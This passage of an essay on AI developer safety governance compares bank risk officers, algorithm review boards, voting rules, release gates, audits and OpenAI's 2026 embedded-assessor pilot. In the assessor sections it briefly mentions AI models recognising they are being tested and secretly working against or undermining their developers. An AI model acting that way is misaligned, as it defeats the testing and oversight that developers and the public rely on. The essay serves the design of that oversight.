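None of this proves that the risk function caused the difference. A board worried about mortgages might promote its risk officer one year and cut its mortgage lending the next, which would make it seem that the promotion reduced the risk. Ellul and Yerramilli checked for one version of this problem, in which a bank's past risks influence its present controls. But nobody has randomly assigned strong and weak risk officers to banks, and no statistical check can replace that experiment.

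The index also measures rank and independence more than the power to block anything. It therefore supports making the head of a review body senior and well paid, but provides much less evidence on whether that person should hold a veto.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that during the 2007–2008 financial crisis, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had less negative share returns and a better return on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. The result for reporting lines lends some support to giving a small review body a direct line to the board. However, shareholder returns are a poor measure of safety, especially at an AI developer, where people outside the company may bear most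 of the harm.

### When a risk officer makes a bank bolder

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that large American banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to use more of the new, risky derivatives. The paper suggests two reasons. The officers brought methods for getting the highest return from a given amount of risk, and the new derivatives suited those methods. Managers on the trading desks also policed themselves less once a specialist was in charge of risk.

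The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. Pernell and colleagues studied what followed when a bank created the post, while Ellul and Yerramilli scored how much standing and independence the risk function had. A bank could create the post but still have a weak risk function if it paid the officer modestly and kept them away from the board. The outcomes also differ, since a bank can hold more derivatives and still lose less in a crisis if it uses them to offset other risks. Some conflict remains, because the banks with high scores also traded fewer derivatives.

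An AI developer can check with little effort whether a new head of safety has made its product teams less careful, by counting the hazards each team finds for itself in the year before the appointment and the year after. If the safety office finds more hazards while the teams find far fewer, the office is probably replacing their work instead of adding to it.

### Spacecraft and power lines

Organisations may also need different kinds of reviewer because their risks behave differently, as Kaplan and Mikes argue in *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand*. One of their cases is Hydro One, the Canadian utility whose small risk team ran the popular workshops. Its risks built up gradually from decisions in many departments, so it helped to have someone who got the departments talking and compared what they said.

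The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds robotic spacecraft for NASA, uses a tougher method. Boards of independent technical experts question a project's engineers about their designs in deliberately confrontational meetings. The engineers are very good and used to being right, and nobody can bring a spacecraft back from Mars for repair. The projects also last for years and their main risks change slowly, so a board can do useful work without meeting often.

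An AI developer has both kinds of risk. Publishing a model's files is rather like launching a spacecraft, because the developer can't recall the copies. The memory and posting features are more like Hydro One's departments. But neither organisation handled 24 releases a month, and a board modelled on the laboratory's could not question that many teams properly. Kaplan and Mikes studied organisations they thought were doing well, so their case studies are better evidence of how the methods work than of how much harm the methods prevent.

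### Committees that approve algorithms

Some organisations already have boards that decide whether staff may use an algorithm. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people between July and September 2023. The interviewees worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits, and eight of them described a review board.

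| Sector | Boards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2 | Both boards decide by consensus |
| Health | 4 | One decides by majority vote, one by unanimous vote and one through its co-chairs; one only advises |
| Technology | 1 | The board only advises |
| Government | 1 | The board only advises |

Both finance boards reviewed every model but matched the depth of the review to the risk. One interviewee in finance said that a low-risk approval could be almost instant, while a complex one took two weeks to a month. In health care, approval could take more than a year if the algorithm worked with patients' electronic records. So a board with the power to refuse doesn't have to be slow if it sorts its work by risk.

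Six of the 17 interviewees said enforcing responsibility was difficult, which was a particular problem where the board could not refuse anything. More of them, 13, saw tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said people in their organisations considered governance a cost because it slowed development. When Hadley and colleagues asked what made governance work, ten interviewees named a fit with existing procedures and six named support from leaders.

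Nobody could say whether the five boards with power prevented more harm than the three without it. Some organisations counted reviews, approvals or overdue findings, but none had a threshold for success. One interviewee in finance used the absence of public failures, which a board could achieve by luck. The lack of clear measures may put board members' jobs at risk, because responsible AI staff were often among the first to be let go when they had no results to point to. The sample is also small and made up of people who were likely to be involved in such work.

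### How a board votes

Formal power depends heavily on the voting rule. A unanimous vote gives every member a veto, while in a majority vote a lone expert can be outvoted. Suppose reviewers judge independently, and each wrongly objects to a harmless release 5% of the time and correctly objects to a dangerous one 30% of the time.

| Board | Harmless releases it blocks | Dangerous releases it blocks |
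|---|---|---|
| Three members, any one can block | 14% | 66% |
| Twelve members, any one can block | 46% | 99% |
| Twelve members, seven must object | Almost none | 4% |

In every row except the last, the first column is 1 − 0.95ⁿ and the second is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, where n is the number of members. With these invented figures, the large board stops nearly everything dangerous but also nearly half of what is harmless, and majority rule makes the same board almost useless. Three reviewers who can each block a release look like the best compromise. Some interviewees on boards of 12 or more members described something close to this, with subcommittees of three or four people doing the reviews.

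In practice, the gain from adding members would be smaller, for the same reason as with OpenAI's three proposed vetoes over training. The case against majority rule still holds, because if only the specialist in biological risk can see the danger, her 11 colleagues should not be able to outvote her.

### A break-even point for a gate

Blocking power is worth having when the harm it prevents exceeds the delay it causes. Let h be the share of releases that contain a serious hazard, g the extra share of those hazards that the company fixes because of the gate, L the loss from each hazard that gets through, and d the average delay to a release. Measuring L and d both in days of delay, the gate pays for itself when

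h × g × L > d

Take g as 0.07, which was the powerful office's lead over the small role in the earlier invented figures.

| Releases behind the gate | Share with a serious hazard | Average delay | Loss needed to justify the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 a month | 2% | 3 days | More than 2,143 days |
| The riskiest six | 8% | 3 days | More than 536 days |
| The riskiest six, with more reviewers | 8% | 1 day | More than 179 days |

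A gate in front of every release makes sense only if the typical serious hazard would be catastrophic for someone. If the gate covers only the riskiest quarter of releases and the company hires enough reviewers to keep the queue short, it is worthwhile even when the typical serious hazard is one-twelfth as bad. The last two rows of the table assume that sorting puts every serious hazard into the riskiest six releases. The hotel review shows how that assumption can fail, because the model update behind it was rated low risk.

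The loss also depends on whether the company can undo the harm. If a feature gives bad restaurant advice, the company can switch it off and lose almost nothing by having launched it. L is so large that the exact delay hardly matters when the harm is irreversible, such as a patient's death or harm from a published model, which the company can't withdraw.

### Separating the helpers from the veto

A developer can combine the designs by leaving its coordinators without formal power and giving a veto to a safety officer who takes no part in the coordinators' work.

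Three of the organisations with review boards also had one named person, often with a title such as chief AI officer, who could approve algorithms. The interviewees thought that a single decider was quick and made responsibility clear. But they also thought that one person might know too little, have too much to do or face a conflict of interest, and that the arrangement depended on that person's personality and worked less well when they left. Most of these objections are weaker if the officer acts on the coordinators' comparisons and has a deputy with the same authority.

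The engineer who noticed the clinic would still have a reason to keep quiet, since the officer can read the hazard log. The developer can reduce this incentive by limiting the veto to a short published list of harms, such as death, serious injury, loss of control over a model, and the exposure of private facts. Engineers could then report any other problem without risking the launch date.

But the hotel review is on that list, so the veto would still discourage disclosure in a case where disclosure matters. To encourage reporting, the developer could lend engineers first to teams that report a listed hazard themselves, and later to teams whose hazards the reviewers had to discover.

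*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes pairing a deployment team with a board that oversees it, for AI systems used inside a company. The team can answer daily questions about who may use a new model and for what. The board has time to notice if the team has granted 40 exceptions in a month. This suits a fast-moving company because most decisions don't have to wait for a meeting of senior people. The weakness is that the board sees only what the team reports, so it needs the right to read the team's records.

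### A small body that writes to the board

The easiest addition to a coordinating role is the right to report directly to the board. Every quarter, the head of the review body could send the directors one page listing each serious hazard the company has accepted, who accepted it and what the reviewers had advised. The chief executive would receive the page at the same time and could comment on it but not edit it.

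The evidence on banks' reporting lines gives this some support. A regular page also avoids singling anyone out, as a fixed date for escalation does. But a board that meets a few times a year can't act quickly. Its directors will read about most hazards after the launch, so the page works mainly by making executives think about how their signatures will look. If a release could do irreversible harm next week, the developer needs someone inside the company who can stop it.

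### Auditing the safety process

Internal auditors can tell the board whether either design works as described. Gomez and colleagues sort audits into three levels. A model audit checks the model's dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards work. An audit of the surrounding systems covers areas such as access controls and monitoring. A governance audit examines who makes decisions, who can overrule them and how disputes are escalated.

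They judge model audits the most direct, but also the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date. Governance audits should be cheap and cause little delay, and their findings should last because structures rarely change. That last assumption looks optimistic after OpenAI's repeated changes to its safety review in 2026.

Audit frequency matters for the same reason. Gomez and colleagues put major model releases at roughly one every 110 days, so a company that audits once a year would make about three major releases between audits. More frequent audits take more time from the people who do the safety work, but the company can reduce that burden by checking a sample of hazard log entries. If 10% of the entries list a fix that doesn't work, an auditor who picks 20 at random and repeats the original tests has an 88% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰). With 10 entries, the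 chance is 65%.

An in-house audit team is safer with sensitive files than an outside firm but less independent. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company hires outside specialists and gives them the access each task requires. This is probably the only realistic choice for a developer with two coordinators, because employing more auditors than reviewers would make little sense.

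### Outside assessors at OpenAI

A developer can also invite outsiders to work inside the company for a time. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent assessors would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later the company published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that a developer should have time to fix problems before the assessors publish them.

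Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. A model may do its worst damage while only the company's own staff are using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see by questioning the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. According to the post, such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, though Apollo does this kind of work and benefits if developers agree.

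OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them, and METR studies how capable and dangerous models are. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, investigates model behaviour, and Goodfire, a company, analyses what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | Subject | Stated limits |
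|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold some information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second project still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
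| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The pilot also had a political motive. According to ITPro, OpenAI said the pilot supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that includes independent assessment of safety controls. A company can drop a voluntary commitment more easily than it can avoid a state audit law such as Illinois's, but a legal duty to have an audit achieves little if the auditor can't see the evidence.

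### What the assessors may see and publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. From early December, Transluce staff would work at OpenAI with a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model. They could read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts of earlier training and tests, and safety case documents. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

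OpenAI approves the staff whom the nonprofit Transluce sends and can ask for redactions before publication. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the complete report, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to that committee. During its six-week visit, Transluce therefore has a clearer way to reach the directors than OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group does.

Apollo has a similar right to explain its limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" and treats as an essential part of the deal. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI can't demand a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI won't confirm something.

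OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The rule has a reasonable motive, since one employee's recollection may be wrong, but it also gives the company some control over testimony about itself. An engineer like the one who saw the clinic could not describe it to an assessor in confidence unless she was on the list.

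### The criticism

Many safety researchers said that OpenAI had delivered much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said that conversations with staff matter because they show assessors what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to people who weren't on the list.

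OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside safety work. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said that Altman had overpromised and that the company was quietly abandoning the promise. The firings could frighten other staff, thezvi argues. Whether or not they were justified, an employee deciding how much to tell an assessor will probably have them in mind.

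Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors may examine and gives each of them different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The article also says that three outside researchers had six days on site in total during the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed key details or were overconfident. More access would not have solved that problem without more time.

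The dispute became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale expected Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company planned to give at first, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, as well as transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to put pressure on OpenAI while talks continued. Neither side publicly named a request that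 OpenAI had refused.

Without such an example, outsiders can't tell who is right about the negotiations. On the substance, Apollo has the better argument. One of the four claims it is supposed to test is that models have not tried to undermine their developers during internal use, and records from a training run can't establish that. Apollo can't do the whole job with the initial level of access, but it might be able to if OpenAI widens that access for the later stage, as Chen's wording allows.

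The right to speak publicly has already been useful, because without it nobody outside would know about the disagreement. But none of the four assessors can stop a release, and none has the job of comparing one product team's assumptions with another's. Visitors who stay for six weeks or four months would struggle to make that comparison as well as a coordinator who knows the teams. They are better placed to check the coordinator's work, for example by sampling the hazard log and repeating the tests.

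### Matching the design to the developer

The table gives a suggested arrangement for each of five situations. These suggestions are based on the reasoning and mixed evidence above, because no study has compared the arrangements at AI developers.

| Number of teams | Severity and reversibility | Dependence between products | Pace of release | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One to three | Minor harm, easy to undo | Low | Any | One or two coordinators who report to the chief executive |
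| Eight or more | Mostly moderate harm, easy to undo | High, through a shared model | Weekly | Three or four coordinators with a fixed deadline for escalation; a gate only for changes to the shared model |
| Eight or more | Some severe harm that nobody can undo | High | Monthly | Coordinators, a separate officer with a veto over listed harms, and internal audit |
| A few | Severe harm that nobody can undo | Low | Every year or two | An independent board of experts for each project, like those at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
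| One team whose model all the others use | Severe harm that nobody can undo | Every product inherits the hazard | Every few months | A central office with its own testers, a gate at each stage and a veto, plus outside assessors |

A large developer will fit more than one row. It can have a central office review new models and coordinators review the features built on them, provided the two groups share a hazard log. Otherwise the coordinators may not learn, for example, that a new model brings up private facts unasked.

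Where the columns lead to different answers, companies should usually choose based on reversibility. No review body can keep up with weekly releases of something that can't be withdrawn, and adding reviewers will help less than releasing it more slowly. If products depend heavily on one another, that is a reason to hire more people to compare them. It doesn't by itself justify a veto, because the coordinators at Eastern University traced the laboratory drains without one.

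A developer can also reduce the need for formal power by making some harms smaller. Suppose the assistant will publish a million posts on its first day, and one in 10,000 exposes a secret. A full launch would harm 100 people before anyone reacted. If the posting team starts with 1% of users, the expected number is one. Deleting the post won't undo the harm to that person, because her colleagues will remember it, but the company can fix the feature before it reaches the other 99%. Two coordinators who can persuade the team to launch in stages may achieve most of what a veto would.
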